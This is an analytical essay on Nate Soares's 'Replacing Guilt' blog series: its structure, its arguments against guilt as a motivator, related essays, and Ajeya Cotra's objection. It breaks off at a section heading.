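# Nate Soares's "Replacing Guilt" series: its structure, aims and argument

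## What the series is and how it is arranged

"Replacing Guilt" is a series of about forty short essays on motivation that Nate Soares, an American AI safety researcher, wrote for his blog, Minding Our Way, in 2015 and early 2016. The essays are about people who work because they would feel guilty if they didn't. Soares argues that guilt is a poor motivator, even for someone with very large goals, and explains how he would get rid of it and what he would replace it with. Some of the examples reflect his work in AI, such as an early fable about a robot that collects stamps, but the series is not about AI.

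Soares was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the technical problems of long-term AI safety, when he posted the opening essay on 19 April 2015. He had been there about a year. On 6 May, MIRI named him its next executive director in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015). He took over from Luke Muehlhauser on 1 June, according to Muehlhauser's *June 2015 Newsletter* (2015), so he wrote most of the series while running the institute. In the self-introduction that MIRI (2015) posted on 31 May, he calls the job his first professional leadership role, after a robotics team, two volunteer theatres and "a startup or two".

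Soares wrote about motivation from experience tinkering with his own, not as a psychologist. He had an audience for this writing in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with given money and time. In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, a June 2015 post inviting questions on the movement's forum, he described "personal growth and mindhacking" as a frequent subject of his blog.

### What Soares set out to do

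In *Replacing guilt* (2015), the first essay of the series proper, Soares describes two kinds of people. Some binge-watch television, feel deeply guilty about it, and turn the guilt into a burning need to get something done the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop working before they fall over, and repeatedly wear themselves out to keep that feeling away. Although the first group looks lazy and the second driven, both have guilt-based motivation, meaning that they work to escape guilt or to avoid it in the first place.

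Soares finds the habit common, "especially among effective altruists", and calls it unhealthy and inefficient. The charge of inefficiency is harder to dismiss for a reader who would gladly suffer for a good cause, because it means that the cause suffers too. In an early post introducing the project, Soares writes that guilt and shame bring on akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) in many of his friends, reduce their productivity and drain their motivation. His evidence is what he has seen in himself and the people around him, and he uses the phrase "in my experience" twice in the two-minute opening essay.

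Soares's stated goal is to remove guilt-based motivation entirely "and replace it with intrinsic motivation". He uses "intrinsic motivation" to mean acting because you yourself want the result, even if the result is for other people. Psychologists mostly use the term more narrowly, for doing something because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable. A woman who hates spreadsheets but spends her evenings on them because she wants fewer children to die of malaria is intrinsically motivated in Soares's sense. Most psychologists would call her motivation extrinsic, though freely chosen. Laboratory findings on intrinsic motivation may therefore not apply to the series, since much of that research concerns puzzles and games that people like rather than dull work towards a distant end.

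The smaller aims are concrete. Soares wants people to binge on Netflix less often, and to feel less miserable when they do. He wants them to feel worthwhile even if they stop working before they are exhausted, and to stop feeling guilty for days over a mistake whose lesson they have already learned. He expects people to binge less once they lose the guilt, although the usual worry is that guilt holds the binges in check.

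He also asks readers to devise their own tools before he offers his, because he thinks people often get more use out of tools they develop themselves.

### The five arcs

The series has five numbered parts, which Soares calls arcs. Two essays come before them and a short conclusion follows, making 41 pieces in all. The last column of the table gives the length of each part in the audiobook, *Replacing Guilt* (2021), which Gianluca Truda read and produced with Soares's permission.

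| Part | Essays | What Soares does in it | Minutes of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminaries | 2 | Argues for spending only the effort your own goal calls for, and for carrying on after a near miss | 17 |
| 1. Fighting for something | 5 | Argues that people can care about things outside themselves, and urges readers to find one | 45 |
| 2. Drop your obligations | 3 | Asks readers to stop doing things merely because they "should" | 27 |
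| 3. Half monkey, half god | 11 | Treats failures to act as intended as facts about a limited creature, to study and work around | 74 |
| 4. The dark world | 10 | Shows how to look at a bad world without despair and draw determination from it | 93 |
| 5. Fire within | 9 | Describes the attitudes of someone who works hard without guilt | 82 |
| Conclusion | 1 | Goes back over the arcs and names the drive that takes guilt's place | 5 |

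The order of the arcs matters because Soares thinks there are several kinds of guilt and that he can address only one of them directly. In the first arc, he tries to turn listless guilt, the vague sense of not doing anything in particular, into guilt about something specific. In the second, he addresses obligations that people carry without really endorsing them. By the start of the third, the remaining guilt is that of people who have honestly decided what they want to do and then find themselves not doing it. Soares believes this is where most guilt in most people comes from. He deliberately shifts guilt to this form because it is the only one he knows how to confront "head-on", as he explains in "Shifting guilt", an essay in the third arc that Truda and Soares quote in the notes to the recording. If he is right, a reader who turns straight to the third arc with only a vague unease, or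 with somebody else's idea of duty, will be working on the wrong problem.

The first three arcs deal with guilt, and the last two with what replaces it. A person who gives up guilt and gets nothing in exchange may stop working, and with the word "replacing" Soares promises that this won't happen. The last two arcs take up about half the series, at 175 of the audiobook's 343 minutes. Their true share is a little under half if the audiobook, like the podcast version, includes the extra essay "The value of a life" in the fourth arc, because Soares lists that essay outside the arcs.

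The division is rough in other ways too. At the end of the series, Soares describes the third arc as a set of techniques for building and maintaining a strong drive, which sounds like replacement. He also returns to guilt late in the fourth arc, in an essay on how to "transmute" it into resolve, his name for the steady determination he wants in its place.

Soares opens the fourth arc by warning that the next few essays might not help people who tend to respond to new difficulties with despair. He also reminds readers of what he calls the law of equal and opposite advice, which holds that a tip that helps one person may be exactly wrong for another. He repeats the reminder in the fifth arc when he discusses desperation, recklessness and defiance, which he calls the "dubious virtues" because each can easily become a vice.

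### The thesis

Soares ends the series with a short statement of what drives him, which also opens *Replacing Guilt* (2022), the collected edition on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. In this statement and the arcs, he argues that people can care about things larger than themselves, and that those who do need neither duty nor guilt as a reason to work for them. Once they have learned what they can from a past failure, in his view, more guilt about it achieves nothing. He writes that in the end "we will be measured only by what actually happens", so at any given moment people need only look at the available actions and take whichever seems most likely to lead to a good future.

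Soares is making two claims. The first is that results count, rather than effort or purity of heart. The second, a psychological claim, is that wanting a result will get a person to work at least as reliably as guilt did. Someone could accept the first and doubt the second, or even use the first to defend guilt, because if only results count and guilt produces more of them, then guilt is worth its misery. The argument therefore depends more on the charge that guilt is inefficient than on the charge that it is unhealthy. Personal experience is also least able to settle the charge of inefficiency, since nobody can live the same year both with and without guilt.

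### Related essays and later work

Soares already had the idea before April 2015. The LessWrong collection ends with a group of his related pieces, all of them older than the opening essay except the conclusion. Three of the older pieces are about productivity and getting oneself to act. The other two, "On caring" and "The value of a life", do more to explain why an author with his readership would write about guilt.

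*On caring* (Soares, 2014), which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 October of that year, starts from scope insensitivity, the failure of feelings to grow in step with numbers. Soares's example is Daniel, a student who has just heard about an oil spill. Daniel decides that he would give three minutes, or three dollars, to clean one oiled bird. He multiplies this by the many thousands of birds that need cleaning and finds that saving them is worth at least two months of hard work or fifty thousand dollars to him, even before he considers hunger, war or the future of humanity. He ends up giving the birds nothing, because too many bigger problems come first. Soares concludes that people should trust the multiplication over the feeling.

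A conscientious reader could easily come away from *On caring* feeling obliged to do more than anyone could. Soares seems to have seen this too. Near the end of the essay, he says that he isn't trying to guilt anyone into giving more, that guilt "doesn't seem like a good long-term motivator", and that he would rather people joined the effort proudly, though he doesn't yet say how they might do that.

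Four months later, in *The value of a life* (16 February 2015), he made a related point through a fable. A dragon demands a yearly tax in gold from a village of people who do not age, and eats those who can't pay. For two years the villagers dig with their bare hands until they collapse, and the dragon eats ten of them the first year and fifty the second. In the third year they feed themselves properly and build picks and shovels. The dragon eats a hundred that year, because the tools have not yet begun to help, but only two the year after. Soares concludes that "you must care for yourself before you care for others." He is already arguing against working to exhaustion, as the second of his two readers does, and he argues entirely from results.

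Soares uses the fable mainly to distinguish the price of a life from its value. Generations later the village has become a civilisation, and saving one more person there costs about as much as a thousand cinema tickets. Anyone who wants to save as many people as possible has to use that price, but this does not mean that a life is worth only as much as the pleasure of a thousand filmgoers. The price is low only because there is a dragon, and Soares treats the gap between price and value as a measure of how bad things are. He argues that the real world has such a gap too, since in some places a few thousand dollars will save someone. He closes *The value of a life* by telling readers who want to join the fight that he would rather they came with "hot fury or cold resolve" than with guilt or shame. Much of the fourth arc develops that idea.

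Soares wrote at least one more essay on the theme while the series was running, *Altruistic motivations* (2 August 2015). In it, he rejects the two usual ways of presenting effective altruism, as a moral obligation and as an exciting opportunity. He finds the first too close to guilt, and he sees the fact that lives are cheap to save as a sign of a damaged world, not a cause for celebration. He wants people to drop the obligation and help if they find it in their hearts to do so.

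Since then his published work has been almost all about AI. The Wikipedia article *Nate Soares* records that he gave a talk at Google in 2017 on open problems in AI alignment, and that he moved from executive director to president of MIRI in 2023, when the institute turned from research towards warning policymakers and the public. In September 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers on the danger of superhuman AI. A copy of *On caring* from his old blog, saved that August, has a banner above the text advertising the book for preorder. Soares does not appear to have written about guilt at any length since the series ended, and the LessWrong collection holds nothing written after the conclusion.

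### Editions and dates

The essays later appeared in other formats, mostly thanks to readers. One reader compiled them into an e-book with Soares's permission. A 213-page paperback, *Replacing Guilt: Minding Our Way*, came out on 29 March 2020. Truda, who had found no audio version, released his recording essay by essay and then, on 25 June 2021, as a single file, in which the series takes up about five hours and 43 minutes. On Goodreads the book has 300 ratings, of which 58 per cent are five stars and about 4 per cent are one or two. People who finish and rate the book are probably not a fair sample of those who try its advice. One admiring reviewer there complains that Soares makes each point at least three times and links forward to posts the reader hasn't reached, both of which are common in blogs.

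Both forums carry every essay under its own title, as well as a collected edition. LessWrong also has a second collection, *Replacing Guilt [Atlas Fellowship]*, labelled for a programme for gifted secondary-school students. The main LessWrong collection is dated 2 March 2022, and readers who go by that date, or by the paperback's, will place the series five to seven years too late. The forum copy of the opening essay keeps its original date.

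The *Replacing Guilt* collection on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the two preliminary essays as part 1, so Soares's first arc is part 2 there and his fourth, "The dark world", is part 5.

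## Finding something to care about and dropping "shoulds"

Before Soares turns to guilt, he asks whose goals people are working towards. In "Half-assing it with everything you've got", the first of the two preliminary essays, he imagines a college student with a paper due. The student could get an A with moderate effort, or work a lot harder and write something much better than the usual A paper. Soares places the possible results on a "quality line", with bad work on the left and excellent work on the right. Parents and teachers urge students to push as far right as they can, and shame those who don't.

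Soares thinks most students react in one of two ways. "Slackers" notice that the line has little to do with what they want, resent the pressure, and hand in a paper that fails or barely passes. "Tryers" mistake the line for their own preferences, and some of them feel guilty even after an A because they could have done better. He thinks both groups waste effort because neither asks what the paper is for.

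The preference curve represents what a student actually wants from the paper, which depends on why they are taking the class. Someone who has already passed may sensibly hand in work worse than an F. Someone who came to learn may have to go well past an A, since grade inflation can make it easier to get an A than to learn the material. Soares tells both to pick their target and reach it with as little effort as possible, leaving a margin because people are overconfident and a student who aims for a D may get an F. Perfectionists can apply their perfectionism to how they write instead of what they hand in. If no version of the task seems worth even the least effort, he suggests dropping the class.

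The obvious objection is that nobody should half-ass saving a life. Soares answers that a target can be very high, even out of reach, and that people should then get as close to it as they can. Even a rescuer at a burning building eventually stops making one survivor safer and goes to help the next person. This answer is fair, but it removes much of the relief for the readers who most need it. Someone who wants to end malaria won't reach that target in a lifetime of work, so the advice amounts to doing as much as possible, which the tryer already does. Soares needs a separate argument about pacing, in the third arc, to tell that person when to stop for the day. He also sees that scrupulous readers may start to feel guilty about every wasted minute, and asks them not to. If they must feel guilty, he would prefer that they feel guilty about missing their own targets, because he might be able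 to treat that guilt.

In the other preliminary essay, "Failing with abandon", someone playing the computer game Civilization plans to be asleep by midnight, notices it is 12:15, and plays until four. Soares thinks people do this because a target they have missed starts to look like an order from an unjust authority, and they enjoy defying it. He suggests remembering who set the target. A player who remembers that she chose the bedtime herself can still go to bed at 12:20.

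### Listless guilt

None of this helps people who have no target. Soares writes the first arc for someone who has played video games for twelve hours and feels they should have been doing something else, but can't say what. He doubts that most people can get rid of this feeling through willpower or by finding a hobby. He mostly sees it in people who are in what he calls "the nihilistic trap". They believe that they can't matter, or that nobody can, and that altruism doesn't exist because humans only ever do what they want.

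Soares thinks a belief in human selfishness can make people feel guilty about playing video games because they only half believe it. Part of them accepts that nothing outside their own pleasure could matter, so they stop looking, while another part still wants something more. A thoroughly selfish person would feel fine after playing for twelve hours, so Soares takes the guilt as a hint that the person cares about something beyond themselves.

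The inference is a little hasty. A selfish person might also feel rotten after twelve hours of games, because they wasted the day or because they are depressed. The belief could also be a symptom of having nothing to work for, since nihilism attracts people in that position. Soares does allow that a person who explores the feeling may find that nothing is missing, or that they only want more for themselves.

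### The stamp collector and the dog

Soares made up the allegory of the stamp collector while arguing with a friend who said he cared only about people close to him, yet ranked online privacy among his highest priorities. When Soares asked why, the friend said he valued other people's freedom only because it gave him a pleasant feeling.

In the allegory, some philosophers find a robot that always chooses whatever will leave it with the most stamps. They discover that it is a computer program that knows about its stamps only through sensors. They reason that since it has no access to the real stamps, it must be trying to maximise the stamp count in its own memory.

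Soares objects that the program has no more "true access" to its memory than to its stamps, because both are parts of the physical world that its actions can change. The philosophers also explain why the program chooses stamps by saying that it chooses a high count, which doesn't explain how it chooses anything. A real explanation would describe the mechanism. The program builds an internal model of the world from its sensor data, predicts how many stamps it would own in the outside world after each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

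Soares grants that someone could build a robot that did maximise its internal counter. To distinguish such a robot from the one in the story, he suggests offering to raise the counter without adding any stamps. The robot in the story refuses, and the philosophers decide that refusing must have more "stampyness" than accepting. When it turns down even better offers, they postulate "micro-stampyness", which it gets in the instant of choosing, before anyone can interfere. Soares then has them observe human beings, who appear to maximise pleasure until one gives money to charity and a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child. The philosophers postulate micro-pleasure to explain these acts.

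The allegory rebuts one argument for universal selfishness, that people can want only what is in their heads because they have access to nothing else. But Soares wrote the robot's answers himself, so the story can't show that human beings resemble the stamp collector rather than the counter-maximiser. To support that claim, he offers readers a thought experiment to try on themselves.

You live alone in the woods with a twelve-year-old dog that you raised from a puppy. A psychologist offers you a dollar to let them shoot it. They will then erase your memory of the conversation and alter your perceptions so that you see and hear exactly what you would have if the dog had lived. They will do the same to anyone else who might notice, so you won't seem crazy.

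Soares says most people refuse, though he gives no numbers. The only difference they would notice afterward is an extra dollar, so those who refuse seem to care whether the dog is alive, not just whether it appears to be. The case resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a life of pleasant illusions, except that in Soares's case a dog dies.

Someone who believes that everyone is selfish can reply that agreeing would feel horrible for the few seconds before the memory goes, and that a dollar is too little to make up for it. Soares's complaint about such replies, as with micro-stampyness, is that they can explain any choice at all, so we learn nothing from them about the one a person made. He has the same complaint about the word "want". If people "want" whatever they do, he needs new words to distinguish stargazing, which he does for fun, from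 donating to charity, which he does for others. Still, the reply would be easier to dismiss if he had offered more than a dollar. Avoiding a few seconds of horror can't be worth very much, so it would be informative if people also refused ten thousand dollars.

Neither story gives anyone a reason to care. Soares can't point to any mistake made by a reader who would take the dollar, and he presents these essays as a reminder that people are allowed to care about the world, not as an instruction to do so. The example also involves a dog that its owner loves, so readers can learn little from it about caring for strangers in distant countries, the people many effective altruists most want to help.

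### Feeling and caring

In "Caring about something larger than yourself", Soares argues that people can care about strangers without feeling much for them. He thinks many people conclude from their weak feelings that they don't care. He compares caring to courage, which is doing the right thing while afraid. He too feels more for his friends than for strangers, and other people often frustrate him, but he says he cares about them anyway, largely "by choice".

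Soares finds in himself strong feelings for the people near him and a quieter sense that it is unfair to value people by where and when they happen to live. He sides with fairness because the favouritism looks to him like a leftover from tribal life. He acknowledges that evolution also produced his sense of fairness, so their origins can't settle which one to follow. His deciding reason is that he approves of fairness on reflection and not of the favouritism. Someone who approved of the favouritism on reflection could use the same reasoning to ignore strangers. Soares accepts this and says his case is no "knock-down argument".

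He also has a trick for people who have decided to care about humanity but can't stand most humans. Many people feel more for a mistreated dog than for a mistreated man. Soares guesses that this is because our brains treat other humans as rivals and schemers. We snap back at a frightened person who snaps at us, though we would pity a puppy that did the same. So he sometimes tries to see the people around him as innocent animals in surroundings they can never fully understand.

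Soares then suggests that readers look for something wrong with the world that moves them, perhaps by asking what they would change if they were omnipotent. The cause can be as small as protecting one person, and they don't need to be able to state it exactly. In the last essay of the arc, he describes human values as "a thousand shards of desire" left by evolution and chance, and he is suspicious of anyone who claims to know exactly what they are fighting for.

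A reader who succeeds in all this may feel worse. Someone who used to feel vaguely bad about watching Netflix now feels bad about a particular thing they could have done instead. Soares knows that this specific guilt often hurts more, and he advises readers who already have plenty of it to consider skipping the essay that recommends the change. He wants the change because you can ask whether a particular task was worth doing and what got in the way, which you can't do with a vague feeling that there must be more to life. But his tools for working through specific guilt come later, so a reader who gives up after the first arc could end up with more guilt than before.

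### Cashing out a "should"

Neglected obligations are one of the most common sources of pointed guilt that Soares sees. For example, people think they should be working on their thesis, don't work on it, and feel terrible. He blames much of this guilt on the word "should".

Soares gives the example of someone who wakes up feeling a bit sick and thinks, "I should go to the pharmacy before work." This thought leaves out the reason for going. If they go, they do so grudgingly, and if they don't, they take this as a sign that they are incompetent or bad. Soares suggests they think instead that if they went to the pharmacy, they would feel better at work. They can then weigh a detour and an awkward conversation against a day of feeling ill, and neither choice makes them a bad person.

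Soares calls this cashing out a "should". He suggests that people who often feel guilty use a tally counter to train themselves to notice the word, and then restate the sentence. "I should call my father this week" might become "if I don't call him, he'll be disappointed and lonely." Changing "should" to "need to" doesn't count, because the new sentence still leaves out the alternatives.

He also criticizes people for using "should" to give every alternative a value of minus infinity. If skipping the pharmacy is worth minus infinity, going is better whatever its finite downsides, so there is no point in finding out what they are. If the same person also "should" be at work on time and can't do both, every option is worth minus infinity and they can't be ranked. Once someone has missed a target, missing it by more makes no difference because the value is already minus infinity, and the Civilization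 player who carries on until four is acting as if this were true.

Cashing out makes the values finite, though they may still be very bad. A student who doesn't finish a paper might fail the course, lose a scholarship and have to leave college. Soares wants the student to consider that possibility anyway, because he thinks people who can't bear to think about failure tend to panic as it gets closer, which makes them more likely to fail.

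In "Not because you 'should'", Soares goes further and tells readers never to do anything merely because they "should". A friend of his was forcing herself to clean her room, and said that if she stopped, the room wouldn't get clean. Soares replied that either she would discover that she didn't care, in which case a messy room was fine, or she would start to worry and find time to clean it because she wanted to. His reply leaves out a familiar third outcome, in which she wants a clean room but still doesn't clean it. Soares mentions this problem but puts it off until the third arc.

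He reasons the same way about someone who wants an ice cream but thinks they should give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity. If they promised never to give out of obligation again, they might feel relieved, which would suggest that they never cared about helping. More likely they would feel a bit hollow and realise that they want both the ice cream and fewer deaths from malaria, and they could then weigh the two. Soares admits that some people will give less if they follow his advice. His practical case for dropping "shoulds" depends on his prediction that charities lose far more when people come to resent their own altruism as a duty, and that most people who drop the duty will eventually return "stronger than ever", perhaps after a self-indulgent spending spree.

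Another friend still worried that without her "shoulds" she might do the wrong thing. Soares answers her in "Your 'shoulds' are not a duty". He argues that there is no "stone tablet among the stars" defining what is right, and that her wish for less suffering is as much her own as her wish for comfort. If she is afraid of doing wrong, he says, that fear comes from something she wants, and she can weigh it like any other desire. He concedes that she might do less good without forcing herself, and promises her other tools.

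Soares keeps some uses of the word "should." He imagines someone with enormous computing power and complete knowledge of your brain printing a list of what you should do. The list would look like a recipe for a utopia, he says, and would include nothing psychologically impossible for you. His example of a true "should" is Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children to safety during the Holocaust. The Nazis caught her, tortured her and sentenced her to death, but she escaped and went back. Soares says he has no idea what she felt, but he imagines she saw the chance to return as an honour. He tells readers to drop the moral impulses that feel like a burden and keep those they would risk their lives for.

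Soares has just told readers not to confuse feeling with caring, so it is strange that he sorts "shoulds" by resentment. A parent who gets up at night for a sick child may resent it but is still right to do so. Soares could reply that the parent wants the child to be well, but then resentment doesn't show that a "should" is false.

### Cotra's objection

The strictest defence of guilt from within effective altruism (EA) is Ajeya Cotra's *The missing mood about EA guilt*. She attacks a wider doctrine that she attributes to "Bay Area rationalist types", and she names neither Soares nor his series. But she mocks advice to dissolve one's notion of "should" and listen to each part of oneself, which is close to what Soares recommends.

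Cotra agrees that some people hinder themselves by constantly dwelling on their faults. But she objects that critics of guilt answer a moral question with career advice. She argues that they would want a man who hits his children to feel guilty, and wouldn't tell him to explore his true values first. So if they tell effective altruists to drop their guilt, they must think that failing to do as much good as possible with a career isn't a real wrong. She wants them to say so openly and defend it.

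She compares the guilty altruist to a Catholic priest who is struggling with celibacy. An atheist friend can help him keep his vow or tell him that Catholicism is false, but it would be ridiculous to suggest that he'd get more of what he values by weighing his wish for sex against his wish to stay abstinent. Pointing out that most people don't hold themselves to such standards doesn't help either, since a soldier who deserts can still have something to feel guilty about even though most people never join the army.

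Cotra also doubts that guilt makes people less effective. She says her sense of obligation makes her more productive, because without it she wouldn't try ambitious, scary things and would have a much more relaxed job. One person's account of herself can't refute Soares's prediction about most people, but his prediction rests on the same kind of evidence. If she is right about herself, guilt sometimes makes people more productive.

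Soares can answer part of this from his own essays, where he does challenge the underlying moral claim. Telling his friend that there is no stone tablet is rather like telling the priest that nobody issued the commandments. But Cotra doesn't believe in the tablet either. She describes herself as a moral anti-realist, which roughly means she doesn't think there are moral facts independent of what people value. She still thinks it rational to feel guilty when you fall short of what you believe is right, and the lack of an outside authority doesn't show that she is wrong.

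His better answer is that he never opposed all guilt. He opens the essay on the student's paper by saying that guilt and shame may be fine for jolting people out of complacency. He adds that he tries hard not to condemn the motives of anyone who puts a lot of effort or money into improving the world. In "Transmute guilt into resolve", he writes that if you want to be helping and are doing nothing, guilt is "a healthy reminder" that you have betrayed part of yourself. He objects to guilt in people who are already doing what they can but blame themselves for needing rest or for not being smarter.

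The concession still depends on what a person wants. Soares says it is "perfectly fine" if some people don't care about anything larger than themselves, and in these arcs he has little to say to a man who hits his children and doesn't mind. This gap matters less because he is writing for people who feel too much guilt, but it means he hasn't given a general account of when guilt is justified.

Cotra's examples also suggest that treating an option as infinitely bad is sometimes sensible. A person who must not give up their comrades even under torture may do better not to weigh the options at all, because the pain will distort the weighing. The same goes for a kleptomaniac in a shop. Soares comes close to granting this when he says that for Sendler, going back "wasn't really a choice".

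For ordinary careers, the remaining disagreement is about how much a person has to do before guilt is out of place. Cotra says she could work much more and spend much less on herself. If she is nevertheless doing what she can, Soares sees no reason for her to feel guilty. If she isn't, it is unclear what he would say, because he describes people who do nothing and people who do as much as their limits allow, and most effective altruists are somewhere in between. Telling them to push as hard as is "healthy and sustainable" doesn't settle whether they do wrong by choosing to do less. On this point Cotra is right that advice about motivation can't replace a moral argument, and Soares doesn't supply one.

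## Dealing with the guilt that remains

Someone who has dropped every "should" they don't endorse can still sit down to work, watch television until two in the morning instead, and feel terrible. In the third arc, Soares first shows how to turn other kinds of guilt into this guilt about not acting as one intended, and then argues that guilt is the wrong response to such failures.

### One guilt and three tools

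In "Shifting guilt", Soares gives the example of a woman who wakes up late the morning after a party, slightly hungover, with a vague sense that she is wasting her life. She starts with what Soares calls refinement, which means asking exactly what she would rather have done. "Studying" is too vague an answer, so she has to name the book and the chapter. She may find that nothing else was more worthwhile, perhaps because the party was for an old friend she sees once every few years, and then the guilt may disappear. But she may instead conclude that she should have worked overtime and given the money to charity.

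She now has an obligation, so she turns to internalization, which means finding out whether she has reasons of her own for wanting to meet it. As with any "should", she imagines dropping it, in this case by never donating again. If part of her protests, she asks why it would be bad to stop. "Because I'd be a bad person" only replaces one obligation with another, so she keeps asking until she can finish a sentence that begins "I prefer worlds where". If she says she wants her friends to think she is generous, Soares has her suppose that they will think so whatever she gives. In his example she still wants to give, because the unfairness of the world bothers her.

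The questions favour the answer Soares hopes for. He tells readers to push past "because then people wouldn't like me", but wanting to be liked is as much a person's own desire as wanting a fairer world. Someone who gives mainly to be liked might do better to admit it.

Finally she applies the filter of realism and asks whether she could really have worked more. For Soares, the answer depends on whether she is already working at the fastest pace she can keep up, not on whether it was physically possible to skip one party. In "Working yourself ragged is not a virtue", he compares people who feel guilty for stopping to a runner who sprints at the start of a marathon and then feels bad about slowing down.

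In "Rest in motion", Soares explains how to think about pace. He used to tell himself that he could rest once he had done the laundry, bought new shoes and fixed the bugs in his code, so every new email felt like a setback. He now thinks of work as a set of streams that never end, since clothes keep wearing out and people keep getting hungry. Rest is one of the streams, alongside chores, earning money, learning and getting better at all of these. He compares people who agonise over every task to a shopper short of money who agonises over every grocery item, although the family has to eat. The shopper would do better to settle the food budget once. In the same way, the woman can decide how much time to give to friends and sleep, and not reopen the question after every party.

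Someone with an endless goal needs this argument about pacing, and it allows them to stop for the day, but it doesn't specify when. People often learn what pace they can sustain by exceeding it. Soares also claims that steady activity takes no effort because doing nothing is boring, which is easier to believe of a researcher who chose his work than of someone packing boxes on a night shift.

If the woman was already going as fast as she sustainably can, she has nothing to feel guilty about. But she may notice that she goes to far more parties than she wants to because her friends press her, or that parties drain her and she only goes in the hope of meeting someone to date. Soares wants her guilt to be about that habit because she can still change it, whereas last night is over. He says the three tools cover practically all of his own guilt, and expects other people to have to invent some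 tools of their own.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Guilt that doesn't track performance*, recommends nearly the opposite. It treats guilt as a sensation, and advises readers to name it and let it pass rather than argue with it. It also traces one kind of guilt to work with no natural end, and suggests fixed hours and rituals to mark the end of the day. Soares's tools suit people whose guilt is about something specific, but for someone whose guilt comes back however well they have worked, the post's advice seems better than refinement, which could give them something new to feel guilty about every morning.

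### Guilt as a threat

Soares makes his main case in "Don't steer with guilt", where he compares guilt to a threat. A member of a tribe might vow to break the legs of anyone who steals their food. If the vow works, nobody steals and they never have to carry it out, which is what they wanted, since violence is dangerous for them too. Someone who makes the same vow against anyone who looks at them funny may end up in a fight every day, and Soares thinks they should ask whether their threats are doing any good.

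Soares thinks guilt works like a threat. People attach it to things they don't want to do, and it succeeds if they never do them and so never feel it. Most people would feel awful if they kidnapped a baby, and they never do it. But someone who feels guilty every week about watching television is repeatedly carrying out the threat, and Soares concludes that they are using guilt incorrectly.

Guilt about not working also makes people feel bad, which makes it harder to work. They then have more to feel guilty about. Soares says people who motivate themselves with guilt therefore tend to alternate between frantic work and depression. Some of them think the good weeks are worth the bad ones. Soares disagrees because, in his experience, the frantic weeks are no more productive than weeks of work he simply wanted to do, even before he counts the time lost to guilt spirals.

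The analogy is incomplete because a threat can fail often and still be worth making. A driver who gets two speeding tickets a year may still drive more slowly than they would without fines. Likewise, someone who binges once a week and feels guilty might binge four times a week without the guilt. To know whether guilt is failing, they would have to know how often they would lapse without it, and they can't work that out from how regularly they feel guilty. Soares's argument therefore also depends on the spiral, because if guilt makes the next lapse more likely, it does harm even as a threat.

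There is some evidence that the threat of guilt works. *Guilt, Shame and Academic Misconduct* found that students who expected to feel guilt and shame were less inclined to engage in contract cheating (getting someone else to do their assignments). This finding is about intentions, and it fits Soares's account of guilt as a threat that never has to be carried out.

Drinking is closer to his problem cases, because people do it repeatedly and regret it. Cox, Oldham and colleagues (2025), in *Feelings of Guilt and Remorse After Alcohol Consumption*, analysed survey answers from 40,708 adults in England whose drinking put them at increased risk of harm. Of these, 13.3 per cent had felt guilt or remorse after drinking in the previous six months, most of them less than once a month. The share rose from 9.3 per cent among the lightest drinkers in the group to 20.9 per cent among the heaviest.

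Among these drinkers, those who drink most feel guilty most often, but that doesn't show that the threat of guilt fails to limit drinking. Heavier drinkers also have more to regret, and Cox and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they can't tell whether guilt leads to drinking or drinking to guilt. The interviewers also asked about guilt only if people already drank at risky levels, so the figures leave out anyone who stops at two glasses because they would feel guilty after a third. Soares's own evidence has the same problem, because the friends who come to him for help with guilt are the ones for whom it isn't working.

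### Treating lapses as an experiment

Soares recommends replacing guilt with "Science!" He says a person who has just binged on Netflix should ask what set it off and how they could have avoided it, write down some hypotheses, and try a fix. If they binge again, they have learned that this fix doesn't work and can try another. For example, someone who suspects that they binge on evenings when they come home too tired to choose anything else might leave a novel on the sofa. If that fails, they might try going to bed at nine.

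They also have to decide whether the habit is worth fixing. Five minutes a day adds up to about thirty hours a year, so even a small habit can be worth some attention. If other things matter more, Soares tells them to leave it alone and accept occasional lapses so they can spend their time elsewhere. This choice alone removes a good deal of guilt, because many people feel bad about habits they have never seriously considered changing.

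"Be a new homunculus" adds a routine for when guilt strikes. A homunculus is an imaginary little person inside the head who looks out through the eyes and steers the body. Soares suggests closing your eyes and opening them as a new homunculus, just installed, with no loyalty to the old one's mistakes. People use the same trick against the sunk cost fallacy, for instance to decide whether a trip is still worth taking after buying a nonrefundable ticket. The new homunculus notices the guilt, writes down the pattern behind it, spends a timed five minutes thinking of ways to change that pattern, and then dismisses the feeling.

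The experiments are informal, with one subject and no control group, but that hardly matters when a failed fix wastes only an evening. The effort they take is a more serious problem, because a person who can't make themselves stop watching television may not manage to write a postmortem about it either. Soares's method depends on the person wanting the change enough to keep experimenting after the guilt has gone.

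### "I was using that"

Soares says that when he offers to help people get rid of their guilt, the most common objection is "Hey wait! I was using that!" Some people tell him they would do horrible things without it. He finds this about as likely as the claim that people would do horrible things if they stopped believing in God, since their reasons for not wanting to do them would remain. Others say they need guilt to learn from their mistakes, and he takes this objection more seriously.

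Soares answers with a story in "Update from the suckerpunch". A girlfriend was coming over at nine in the evening, but he had another commitment at seven that ran hours late. He didn't call her because there was no convenient moment to step out. When he got home at eleven, she was sitting on the bed, worried. He saw at once that her evening had been far worse than the slight awkwardness of a phone call, and says it felt like being punched in the gut. He could also have spent days regretting it afterwards.

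Soares would keep the first shock of regret and drop the days of regret that follow. He argues that the shock is strong enough to teach the lesson, so people should change their plans immediately, while it hurts. More regret won't make the evening any better for her.

Some people reply that their friends need to see them suffer, or will think less of them. Soares admits he has little to offer here. He says he has seen groups of friends with a tacit pact against outperforming each other, and he prefers friends and lovers who don't demand a "pound of flesh". This is unfair to the girlfriend. She might want to know that he is sorry without wanting him to be mediocre, and if he cheerfully moved on within a minute, she could reasonably wonder whether he would call next time. Soares may be right that days of misery are a poor way to reassure her, but she would need some other reassurance, such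 as an apology or a phone call the next time he is out late.

### Blame for the impossible

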